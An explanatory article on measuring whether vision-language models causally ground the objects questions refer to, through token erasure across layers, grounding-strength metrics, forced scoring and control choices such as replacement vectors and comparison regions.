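# Whether vision-language models ground the objects a question refers to, and how grounding strength is measured causally

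## How a vision-language model answers a question about an object

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about images. Developers mostly judge VLMs by the share of their answers that are correct, but a correct answer may not depend on the part of the image the question is about. Researchers test whether it does by changing the image, or the model's internal representation of it, and measuring how the answer changes.

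GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs with labeled objects, includes the question "What color is the cart?" The correct answer is "golden", but *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, answered "silver". A model that answered correctly could have reached the same word in three ways. It could have used the pixels of the cart, which is the *referenced object*, the object the question is about. It could have used the rest of the scene, since a cart on a gilded carousel is probably gilded too. Or it could have answered without using the picture, because "golden" was a likely reply based on the question's text alone, a tendency researchers call a *language prior*.

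*Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) tested how well an earlier generation of models filled in a missing caption word with the whole image, with only the matching region removed, and with no visual input. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran similar tests on newer open models with POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the picture. They took questions where the object was present and blacked out its pixels. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 97% of the time with the original images and 87% with the object blacked out. Blacking out an object leaves its silhouette, so they also covered the whole bounding box, and the model answered yes 71% of the time. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, it still answered yes 63% of the time. With no image at all, its accuracy on POPE was 50%, which is chance level. The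 model can therefore get many of these questions right from the surrounding scene, but almost none from the wording alone.

The text of other benchmarks reveals much more about the answers. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions presumably explain some of this accuracy, but not the paper's finding that a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat all the frontier multimodal models on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

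### From patches to an answer

Most current VLMs share a template that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The software first cuts the image into small square patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and the connector, often a very small network, projects those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. Each resulting vector is a *visual token*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, write the two steps as

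$$V = f_C(f_V(P)),$$

where $P$ is the grid of patches, $f_V$ the encoder and $f_C$ the connector. The grid enters the language model as a single line in reading order, so that the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ of a grid $W$ patches wide gets the index $rW + c$. In a grid 24 wide, counting from zero, the patch in row 10 and column 5 becomes token 245. The tokens whose patches overlap the cart's bounding box or outline are its *object tokens*. They seldom form one unbroken run, because each new row of the cart starts a full grid width later.

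Object tokens don't perfectly isolate information about an object, because every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder. A token over the cart may carry some information about the street behind it, and vice versa. Lan and colleagues raise this issue about one of their own tests, in which they dropped 75% of the visual tokens at random and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% in accuracy.

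The language model takes the visual tokens and the question's text tokens as one sequence and passes it through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. At every position it maintains a vector, the *hidden state*, which is the model's working representation at that point in the sequence. Each layer adds to this vector twice. With a normalization step left out, Gupta and colleagues give the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

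$$\hat{H}_i^{(\ell)} = H_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(H^{(\ell-1)}\big)_i, \qquad H_i^{(\ell)} = \hat{H}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\hat{H}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

*Attention* moves information between positions. To update a position, the layer compares that position's "query" vector with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, and uses the results to give each source a weight. The weights sum to one. The layer then adds up the sources' "value" vectors in proportion to their weights. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The *feedforward network*, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each position separately, using only the information already there.

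The last position in the sequence is the answer position. Its final hidden state determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token. So if "golden" comes from the cart's pixels, attention must have carried information from the cart's image tokens to the answer position, either directly or through tokens in between, such as "cart" in the question.

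The order of the image and question matters because these language models use a *causal mask*, which prevents each position from using information from later positions. Most developers recommend putting the image before the question, which means the question cannot influence the visual tokens at any layer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) checked this in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the hidden states of image patches with those from the image shown alone. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference from 1 to the system prompt, which comes before the image. With the question first, the average dropped to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

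Placing the question before the image lowered accuracy on NaturalBench from 0.351 to 0.270, under a score that gives a group zero if any answer in it is wrong. This is apparently because the answer position then draws too little on the question, which is hundreds of tokens back. The causal mask also stops each visual token from drawing on visual tokens later in reading order, a restriction with no obvious rationale for images. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) found that relaxing the mask for visual tokens improved performance, even in a model trained with it.

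Because the image comes before the question, the cart's tokens hold the same content whether the question is about the cart's color or the horse beside it. Any processing specific to the question happens at later positions, which makes it easier to measure how the model uses an object.

### Three meanings of "grounding"

The literature uses one word for three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

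In much of computer vision, grounding means *localization*, where the model is given a phrase and outputs the location of the matching object, usually as bounding box coordinates. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define the term this way. Interpretability researchers often use it to mean *decodable information*, where a small trained classifier, called a probe, can recover the cart's color or position from the model's hidden states. The third sense is *causal use*, where changing only the object's representation changes the answer.

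Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, make a similar distinction between locating an object and using it to answer. They argue that a box produced as a side task can look like a sensible explanation without any connection to how the model arrived at its answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, go further and doubt that a model with accurate boxes always links an object's name to the visual tokens that cover it.

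The main subject here is causal use, with boxes and probes discussed where relevant. Tests of causal use usually need access to hidden states, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown how much of this evidence applies to the largest commercial systems.

### Why accuracy, attention maps and probes fall short

As the blacked-out objects above illustrate, *Where To Look?* (2026) states that good task performance does not establish that a model uses the relevant region. Reich and Schultz measured the gap between accuracy and grounding for UpDn, an older question-answering model that receives an image as a list of detected objects. They counted an answer as grounded if it stayed the same when the model got only the relevant objects and changed when it got only the irrelevant ones. On one GQA-based test, UpDn answered 64.5% of questions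 correctly. Its answers were both correct and grounded for 18.7% of all questions, and correct but ungrounded for 45.9%. The test probably undercounts grounded answers somewhat, since a yes/no answer can stay the same by chance when the relevant objects are removed, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Attention maps, which display the attention weights over the image as a heatmap, give only partial evidence of how the model used the image. A weight measures a position's share in a sum, but not what that position contributed or what later layers did with it. A low weight at the answer position is also ambiguous, because the information may have moved into the question's tokens several layers earlier. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found deep layers attending to the right evidence even on questions that the model got wrong.

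*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map signals a trustworthy answer. Across three open models and 3,090 examples, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate regions of focus was 0.001. Attention still mattered to the computation, since masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 in PaliGemma-3B.

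Deleting the attended region and asking again is a fairer test of a map, provided that a random region of equal size serves as a comparison. The results vary a lot:

| Source and benchmark | What the test measured | Attended region removed | Random region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, GQA | Correct answers that changed | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| *AnswerMap*, TextVQA | Correct answers that changed | 18.8% | 8.2% |
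| *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, V* Bench | Accuracy, from 83.8% before masking | 36.5% | 77.7% |

*AnswerMap* (2026) used the attention of an ordinary VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, at the layer that had done best in a preliminary search. On GQA, the most attended region mattered no more than a random one, but on TextVQA, where the answer is usually text in the image, it mattered about twice as much. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested the attention of a dedicated component for finding relevant regions, whose map clearly picked out what the answer depended on. Some attention maps therefore do show which regions the model uses, but it took an intervention to identify those maps.

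Probes have a different weakness, which is that training will find any usable pattern in the hidden states, including one the model never uses. In an image-first prompt, a probe that recovers "golden" from the cart's tokens would recover it just as well if the question were about the horse. Mann and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from a single hidden state of Qwen2-VL-7B, whether the model's answer on POPE would be right. Its AUROC (the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one) was above 0.95. But destroying about half of the hidden state's dimensions at the layer where this signal peaked lowered the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. This shows that a property can be easy to decode from a layer even when the model can answer about as well without much of that layer. It doesn't prove that the destroyed dimensions were unused, because the model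 may keep other copies of the information.

### What an intervention can show

An intervention runs the same model on the same question twice, with one component altered in the second run. Because everything else stays fixed, any difference in the answer must come from the alteration. Comparison conditions are needed to tell whether the difference comes from losing the *cart* or from the damage that any alteration does.

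Erasing an object's tokens tests *necessity*, or whether the answer gets worse without the object's information. Restoring them in a run where the image or its representation has been corrupted tests *sufficiency*, or whether they are enough to recover the answer. The two tests can give different results. If the carousel around the cart also suggests gold, erasing the cart may change nothing, even though the cart's tokens alone would have been enough. *AnswerMap* makes the same point about occlusion, noting that when one part of an image is covered at a time, redundancy in the rest can hide that part's importance.

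Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, set out probability versions of both ideas. Let $p_{\text{all}}$ be the probability of the model's original answer with every object available, $p_{\text{rel}}$ its probability with only the relevant objects, and $p_{\text{irrel}}$ its probability with only the irrelevant ones. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{rel}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{irrel}}.$$

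Comprehensiveness measures whether the relevant objects are necessary for the answer. A well-grounded answer has a low sufficiency score, since little is lost when only the relevant objects remain, and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.80 with the full image, 0.79 with only the relevant objects, and 0.78 with those objects removed. The sufficiency score of 0.01 would suggest good grounding by itself, but comprehensiveness is only 0.02, so the model probably hardly used the image. Reich and colleagues found many questions with this pattern, so their metric requires both conditions to hold for the same question.

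Studies of VLM internals usually report the effect of an intervention in *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the log-probability falls from −0.51 to −1.20, a drop of 0.69, which is the same for any halving. Log-probability can change when accuracy doesn't, because "golden" at 0.30 may still be the most likely word. On POPE, Lan and colleagues found that blacking out the object shrank the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", though the answer often stayed "yes". Grounding strength, the main measure of causal use here, is the largest drop in the correct answer's log-probability at any layer when the object's tokens are erased.

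*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures localization as the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 square units and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. Liu and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the true box meets a threshold, and they average the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A box with an IoU of 0.33 would fail at all three. *Where To Look?* calculates the IoU between each patch and the object's box and correlates it with the patch's causal effect. These values need careful interpretation, because a patch wholly inside a box with a hundred times its area has an IoU of only 0.01.

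To compare groups of questions, such as those a model got right and those it got wrong, researchers use *Cohen's d*, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If erasing the object lowers the log-probability by 0.9 on average in one group and by 0.5 in the other, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium effect. The groups would still overlap heavily. If the values are normally distributed, a random question from the first group would show a larger drop than a random question from the second only about 64% of the time.

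## Measuring grounding strength by erasing the object's tokens

Researchers erase an object from a VLM's computation by overwriting the object's tokens with a vector that contains no information specific to it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used an early version of this method, replacing the tokens once, as they entered the language model. This made the model much worse at identifying the object. To measure grounding strength, Gupta and colleagues repeated the erasure at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The method requires knowing which object a question depends on and where that object is, and GQA provides both.

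### From a question to a set of tokens

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) starts from about 113,000 photographs that annotators had described as *scene graphs*. Each node is an object with a bounding box and usually one to three attributes, such as its color or material. The edges are relations between objects, such as "on" or "holding". Software used these graphs to fill in 524 question patterns, which produced 22 million questions. Hudson and Manning then cut these to 1.7 million so that the most common answers would dominate less. This weakened the language prior but didn't remove it. A model that received only the question still got 41% of the answers right, compared with 54% for the best model they tested that also received the image.

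Every question comes with a *functional program*, a list of the steps that lead to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to select the table, filter for white, relate the table to the apple on it, and query the apple's color. In the data files, each step that refers to an object gives the object's ID number, and the scene graph lists a box for that ID. Researchers can therefore match a word in the question to a region of the image without running an object detector. The box is also fairly likely to contain the only object that fits the description, because the software that generated the questions used a plain phrase like "the apple" only when detectors confirmed that there was just one. Otherwise it added a modifier, as in "the apple on the left".

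Hudson and Manning used the same boxes to compute their own grounding score, the share of a model's attention that falls on the relevant region. Two models scored about 80% when they received the image as a list of detected objects, but switching to a plain grid of image features lowered the score to 43%. Gupta and colleagues kept the annotations but measured grounding with an intervention instead of attention.

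They sorted questions by seven operations and chose which tokens to erase separately for each:

| Operation | What the step does | Object tokens erased | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| select | Finds an object | The selected object | Is the bench made of the same material as the scaffolding? |
| filter | Narrows the choice by an attribute | The object that passes the filter | Is the bottle that is made of glass open or closed? |
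| query | Retrieves an attribute | The object with that attribute | What color is the cart? |
| exist | Tests whether something is present | Each object in turn | Are there both plates and spoons in the picture? |
| verify | Checks a property or relation | The main object and the one it relates to, together | Is the boy holding the stick? |
| choose | Picks between two alternatives | The main object and any object it relates to, together | Is the chain black or yellow? |
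| relate | Follows a relation to another object | Only the last object reached | Which kind of furniture is the man on? |

For verify, Gupta and colleagues erase both objects because a relation needs two reference points. If they erased only the boy, the stick's tokens could still suggest that someone was holding it. For relate, they erase only the object the answer names. In their example, which asks what piece of furniture stands to the right of a white refrigerator, they erase the furniture's tokens but keep the refrigerator's, even though the model needs the refrigerator to find the furniture. They reason that intermediate objects don't determine the answer and would add noise to the measurement.

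This choice is reasonable, but it means the relate score measures use of the final object and gives little evidence of whether the model followed the relation. A model that ignored the refrigerator and named the most prominent piece of furniture could get a high score if it read the furniture's tokens.

Gupta and colleagues are less clear about how they sorted the questions than about how they chose the tokens. Most GQA questions take two or three steps, so a question could count under several operations, and they don't state their rule. In Hudson and Manning's catalog, a question like the one about the bench and the scaffolding has two select steps and then a step that compares materials, and the question about the glass bottle ends with a choice between two attributes. Gupta and colleagues always measure the final answer, so if the model finds the bench and the scaffolding but can't compare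 their materials, the error still appears under select.

Many GQA questions have the answer "no" because the object isn't in the picture. Such an object has no node in the scene graph and no box, so there are no tokens to erase. Grounding strength can therefore only be measured for questions about objects in the scene graph, even though a model might need to process the image just as thoroughly to determine that there is no bag by the door.

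### One clean run and 36 altered runs

Gupta and colleagues drew 500 questions for each operation, 3,500 in total, from GQA's balanced training split. That split is public, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's training data may include some of the questions.

For each question they first run the model unaltered and save its hidden states. At every layer $\ell$ they average the hidden states $H_j^{(\ell)}$ over the set $\mathcal{V}$ of all visual tokens:

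$$\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} H_j^{(\ell)}.$$

This average comes from the same image at the same layer, so it keeps the general character of the scene and should resemble the vectors that the next layer normally receives. Other replacement values are possible, and the choice affects some results.

They then run the model again and stop at layer $\ell$. They overwrite the hidden state of every token in the object's set $\mathcal{B}$ with $\mu^{(\ell)}$, leave all other visual tokens and all text tokens as they were, and let the remaining layers finish. With $I$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $a$ for the correct answer, the fall in log-probability is

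$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \log p(a \mid I, q) - \log p\big(a \mid I, q;\ \text{ablate}(\mathcal{B}, \ell)\big).$$

A positive value means that the erasure made the correct answer less likely. One altered run for each of the 36 layers plus the clean run makes 37 forward passes per question, or about 130,000 for the whole sample. The resulting 36 values form a curve over the layers, and grounding strength is its highest point:

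$$\mathrm{GS} = \max_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}.$$

Suppose the unaltered model gives "golden" a probability of 0.60 for the cart. Erasing the cart's tokens at layer 4 lowers the probability to 0.25, at layer 16 to 0.40, and at layer 30 to 0.58. The log probability falls by $\ln(0.60/0.25) = \ln 2.4 \approx 0.88$ at layer 4, 0.41 at layer 16, and 0.03 at layer 30. If no other layer gives a larger fall, the grounding strength is 0.88.

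Raising $e$ to the grounding strength gives the factor by which the erasure divided the answer's probability. For select questions that the model answered correctly, the average strength was 0.975, a factor of about 2.65, which would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.23. For filter questions answered correctly, the average was 0.214, a factor of 1.24. Because these are averages of logarithms, the factors are geometric means, and individual questions can lie far from them.

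When Gupta and colleagues overwrite the cart's tokens at layer 16, the first 16 layers have already run with the cart intact, and other positions may have copied information from it. The fall at layer 16 therefore measures only what the later layers still take from the cart's tokens. If the overwriting applies to each layer's output, as the formulas imply, the fall at the last layer must be zero, because no later layer reads the visual tokens and the answer depends only on the final state of its own position. Grounding strength then can't be negative. If erasing a misleading object makes the correct answer more likely at every other layer, the score is zero, the same as for an object that has no effect.

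Other research suggests that the curve should usually be highest in the earlier layers. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed all the image tokens partway through several models. Captions lost most of their accuracy when the tokens were removed in the shallow layers, and lost less the later they were removed. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They blocked attention between parts of the input in LLaVA models answering GQA questions, and found that information about the relevant objects moves into the question's tokens in the middle layers. Once the word "cart" in the question carries the color, erasing the cart's visual tokens may change little, so a value near zero at layer 30 doesn't show that the model ignored the cart.

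### How to score an answer the model may not have given

Gupta and colleagues use two separate procedures to judge whether the model was right and to calculate the log-probability. For the first, they let the model generate an answer by taking the most probable token at each step, and compare the result with GQA's answer. For the second, they use *teacher forcing*, or forced scoring. The software appends the correct answer to the question, whatever the model would have written, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. For an answer with $n$ tokens, the log-probability of the whole is a sum:

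$$\log p(a \mid I, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(a_k \mid I, q, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}).$$

Forced scoring gives a value for every question, including the ones the model gets wrong. GQA answers are single words or short phrases, which keeps the calculation simple, but they can still take several tokens. Researchers score multi-token answers in different ways. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), which concerns questions about text documents, adds a term for the token that ends the answer. Without that term, "light" would always score at least as high as "light brown". *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens.

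Gupta and colleagues don't specify whether they divide the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens, which would change the measured drop. Suppose that erasing a table's tokens lowers the probability of "light" from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of "brown" after "light" from 0.9 to 0.8. The probability of the whole phrase drops from 0.45 to 0.16, so the sum of the natural log probabilities falls by 1.03, and the average per token falls by 0.52.

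Forced scoring also ties the result to one exact wording. A model that would otherwise write "Gold" or "The cart is golden" gives the bare word "golden" a low probability, even if it identified the color correctly. This affects grounding strength less than it affects the probability itself, because grounding strength compares the same word before and after the erasure. If "golden" gets a tenth of the total probability of all the ways to express this color, both before and after the erasure, that factor cancels out.

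The ceiling on log-probability is harder to avoid. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to intervening on a model's internal states, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that log-probability *saturates*, meaning that it barely changes once the model is nearly certain. The model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a question has two plausible answers and the correct one leads by 10 logits, its probability is 0.99995. If erasing the object halves the lead to 5, the probability is still 0.993, and the log-probability has fallen by less than 0.01. The measured grounding strength is therefore close to zero, even though the object supplied half of the lead.

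This could affect comparisons between operations. Filter and choose have the lowest grounding strengths of the seven operations and the highest accuracy, about 90%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model answers these questions mostly from language priors, and they have separate evidence from degraded images. But if the model tends to be very confident on these questions, part of the low score may come from saturation.

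Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a specific wrong one, because it doesn't saturate and it cancels out damage that affects both answers equally. If erasing the cart made every color word less likely, the log-probability of "golden" would fall even if the model could still distinguish gold from silver as well as before. But the logit difference can change because the wrong answer's logit changed, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual answers as well. It also requires a suitable wrong answer, which is easy to find for "Is the chain black or yellow?" but harder for "Where is the girl?"

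### When the model's answer is wrong

Grounding strength is always measured for GQA's answer, so it shows how much the model's reply depended on the object only when the model answers correctly. Otherwise, the score describes an answer the model did not give.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B called the golden cart "silver". Suppose it gave "silver" a probability of 0.60 and "golden" 0.20, and erasing the cart lowered "golden" to 0.10. The grounding strength is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model may have misread the cart's color, in which case erasing the cart should also lower "silver", say from 0.60 to 0.20. That is a fall of 1.10 in log-probability, larger than the fall for "golden". Or the model may have taken "silver" from the surroundings, in which case "silver" would stay at 0.60 without the cart. Grounding strength is the same for both errors because it measures only the change in "golden".

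The score depends only on the ratio of the correct answer's probabilities before and after erasure. A drop from 0.012 to 0.005 therefore scores 0.88, the same as a drop from 0.60 to 0.25, even though the smaller drop would not change the model's reply.

*Evidence-RL* (2026), a method for training VLMs to rely more on the relevant part of the image, instead scores the answer that the model itself produced. If $y$ is that answer and $\tilde{I}$ is the image with the object's region neutralized, the score is

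$$s = \log p(y \mid I, q) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{I}, q).$$

This would give 1.10 if the model had misread the cart and zero if it had relied on the surroundings. A high value doesn't mean that the answer is right, since a wrong answer can also depend on the object if the model misread it. *Evidence-RL* therefore combines the score with a separate correctness score, and a wrong answer earns very little reward however much it depends on the object.

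Many studies avoid the problem by leaving out the errors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, analyze only questions that the model answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues couldn't do this because they wanted to explain failures by comparing right answers with wrong ones. Reporting both scores for every wrong answer would help with that. The fall for "golden" shows whether the object's tokens supported the correct answer, and the fall for "silver" shows whether they contributed to the mistake.

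### Taking the maximum over 36 layers

Choosing the largest of 36 values biases the score upward. Although the model's computation is deterministic, overwriting any group of tokens shifts the answer's probability slightly up or down for reasons unrelated to the object. If these shifts were independent from layer to layer and had a standard deviation of 0.1, an object with no real effect would still have an average grounding strength of about 0.21, which happens to match the average for filter questions. Neighboring layers probably produce similar shifts, which would make the actual bias smaller, but a small positive strength isn't by itself evidence that the model uses the object.

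As a check, Gupta and colleagues replaced the maximum with the area under the curve across all 36 layers. The two measures' rankings of the seven operations had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, which, with seven items and no ties, means that only two neighboring operations swapped places. The order of the operations therefore doesn't depend much on using the peak. The check doesn't cover the size of the strengths or the ranking of individual questions within an operation. Measuring the peak for an unrelated region of the same size would show how much of a given strength comes from taking a maximum, since the same bias would apply to both.

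### The size of the box

How much information an erasure removes depends on how many tokens the object covers. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model resizes each image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then merges its 14-pixel patches in groups of four, so one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. GQA's documentation gives the example of a chair 50 pixels wide and 80 pixels high in a picture of 640 by 480. After rounding to the nearest multiples, that picture becomes a grid of 23 by 17, or 391 tokens. The chair's box touches 12 tokens but contains the centers of only 6. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts every token that overlaps the object's outline by at least one pixel. Gupta and colleagues don't give their rule for choosing tokens, and for small objects the choice of rule can double the number erased.

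Boxes also include background. A round plate fills at most 79% of its box, and a stick held diagonally fills very little, so erasing the stick's box may remove much of the boy. Verify and choose can involve two boxes, so they may score higher than select partly because the erasure covers more of the image.

For very large objects there is an effect in the other direction, because the replacement vector is an average that includes the object itself. If the object covers a fraction $f$ of the visual tokens, with average state $\mu_{\text{obj}}$, and the rest of the image has average state $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, then

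$$\mu_{\text{obj}} - \mu = (1 - f)\,(\mu_{\text{obj}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}).$$

Erasing the chair moves its tokens, on average, 97% of the way from the object's state to that of its surroundings. Erasing a bed that fills 60% of the picture moves its tokens only 40% of the way, and the replacement still somewhat resembles a bed.

Object size could produce a false link between grounding strength and correctness. Small objects are harder to recognize, so the model should get more questions about them wrong. Erasing a small object also changes fewer tokens, which tends to lower the measured grounding strength. Correct answers would then have higher grounding strengths on average even if the model relied equally on every object it could see. Comparing questions whose objects have boxes of similar size would test for this.

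In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, erasing an object's tokens had a much larger effect when the tokens bordering it were erased too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 96.1% of the time when asked how two objects were positioned relative to each other. Erasing one object's tokens, on average 4.2% of the image, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Extending the erased area by one token on every side, to 6.7% of the image, reduced it to 89.7%. Erasing the same number of random tokens left it at 94.5%, so the surrounding tokens apparently held information that the model used.

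### Evidence that survives the erasure

Erasure tests only whether the object's tokens are necessary at one layer, so redundant copies of the evidence can hide the object's role. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, a circuit that is active if either of its two inputs is active. Here the inputs could be the cart's visual tokens and the word "cart" in the question.

Models can also compensate for interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads in language models that have little effect in a normal run but take over when researchers disable the heads that usually perform the task. In one study, this backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the component revealed only about 30% of its contribution. If models compensate similarly for erased object tokens, grounding strength underestimates the object's role.

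For questions about position, much of the evidence may lie outside the object's tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three colored squares and asked for the color of the square on a given side of another. They replaced the visual tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from a second picture that carried the opposite order, while keeping the colors the same. Replacing only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer, but when they also replaced the tokens for the strips of background around the squares, the model switched to the color on the wrong side. The vision encoder had spread information about the order of the squares into the background.

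Cui and colleagues then removed the order from all the visual tokens as they entered the language model. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, and further swaps showed that the language model had rebuilt the order in its middle layers. Erasing only the tokens in the object's box at a single layer leaves the background strips in place. A low grounding strength on a left-or-right question could therefore mean that the model guessed, or that it got the object's position from neighboring tokens.

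## Controls: replacement values, comparison regions and edited images

Overwriting the cart's tokens removes what they held about the cart, but it also gives the later layers vectors that they may never have received in training. Either change can make "golden" less likely. A model that inferred the color from the carousel might give "golden" a lower probability after the erasure only because the unfamiliar vectors disrupted the rest of its computation. This would raise its measured grounding strength even though it hadn't used the cart. Researchers can reduce the disruption by choosing the replacement vector carefully, and can estimate how much remains by erasing a region of the same size that the question isn't about.

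### What to put in the object's place

Zeros are the simplest replacement, but an attention layer doesn't treat a zero vector as a missing token. In a language model whose attention has no bias terms, such as the one in LLaVA-1.5, a zero hidden state produces a zero key, which gives a score of 0 with every query. Attention weights are proportional to $e$ raised to the score, so the erased token enters the sum with $e^0 = 1$. If the original token had a score of −3, it entered with $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so erasing it multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 20. Its value vector is also zero, so it adds nothing to the layer's output, while the contributions of the other image and question tokens shrink.

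Averages avoid this particular problem because they keep whatever the visual tokens have in common. Even the mean of the image's own tokens, which Gupta and colleagues use, resembles the model's normal states only roughly. The average of points on a circle lies at the center, which isn't on the circle, and a block of identical vectors is unusual in a photograph unless it shows a blank wall or clear sky. The average also depends on which tokens go into it:

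| Replacement | Source of the values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | None needed | Unlike the states the model normally produces |
| Gaussian noise | Random draws | The effect varies from draw to draw |
| The image's own mean | All visual tokens of the same image | Includes the object, which matters if it is large |
| ImageNet mean | A large set of unrelated photographs | Doesn't fit the lighting or setting of this scene |
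| Mean of neighboring tokens | Tokens around the erased region | The neighbors may hold traces of the object |

Liu and colleagues use the mean over ImageNet's validation photographs as the replacement value. They compute it once and insert it where the visual tokens enter the language model. *Evidence-RL* uses the mean of neighboring tokens and inserts it at the output of the vision encoder.

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, provide some evidence that averages do little harm by themselves. At selected layers, they skipped the attention and feedforward calculations for all visual tokens and substituted fixed averages from 100 examples. They chose the layers so that accuracy on a small validation set would fall by no more than 3%, and the models kept about 94% of their accuracy on the test questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B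 tolerated the averages in many early and late layers but was sensitive to them between roughly layers 14 and 21. If the averages were harmful by themselves, they should have done damage at every depth. However, this method replaces only what a layer adds to the hidden state, which is a milder intervention than overwriting the whole hidden state, as Gupta and colleagues do.

*Evidence-RL* compared three replacement values by how well they separated the region with the evidence from other regions, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over two settings, the mean of neighboring tokens scored 0.669, zeros 0.641 and Gaussian noise 0.629. The mean scored highest in both settings, but its lead over zeros is small, and noise did slightly better than zeros in one setting. All three averages are closer to chance than to perfect separation.

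The paper explains the order by splitting the state of the erased tokens into two parts, $h = b + e$, where $b$ is what the surroundings would lead one to expect and $e$ is the evidence specific to the object. An ideal erasure would remove $e$ and keep $b$. If $\delta$ is the error that the neighbors' mean makes in estimating $b$, and $J$ is the sensitivity of the answer's logit to the tokens, then the logit changes by approximately

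$$\Delta F_{\text{mean}} \approx J(\delta - e), \qquad \Delta F_{\text{zero}} \approx -J(b + e).$$

Suppose the evidence adds 2 to the logit of "golden", the expected part adds 3, and the neighbors' mean misses the expected part by up to 0.5 in either direction. Replacing the object with zeros then lowers the logit by 5, while replacing it with the mean lowers it by 1.5 to 2.5. The approximation holds strictly only for small changes, and replacing a whole object isn't small. The paper writes the noise replacement as $b$ plus a random error, but its implementation inserts random vectors with an average of zero, which would also remove $b$. That could be why noise did no better than zeros overall.

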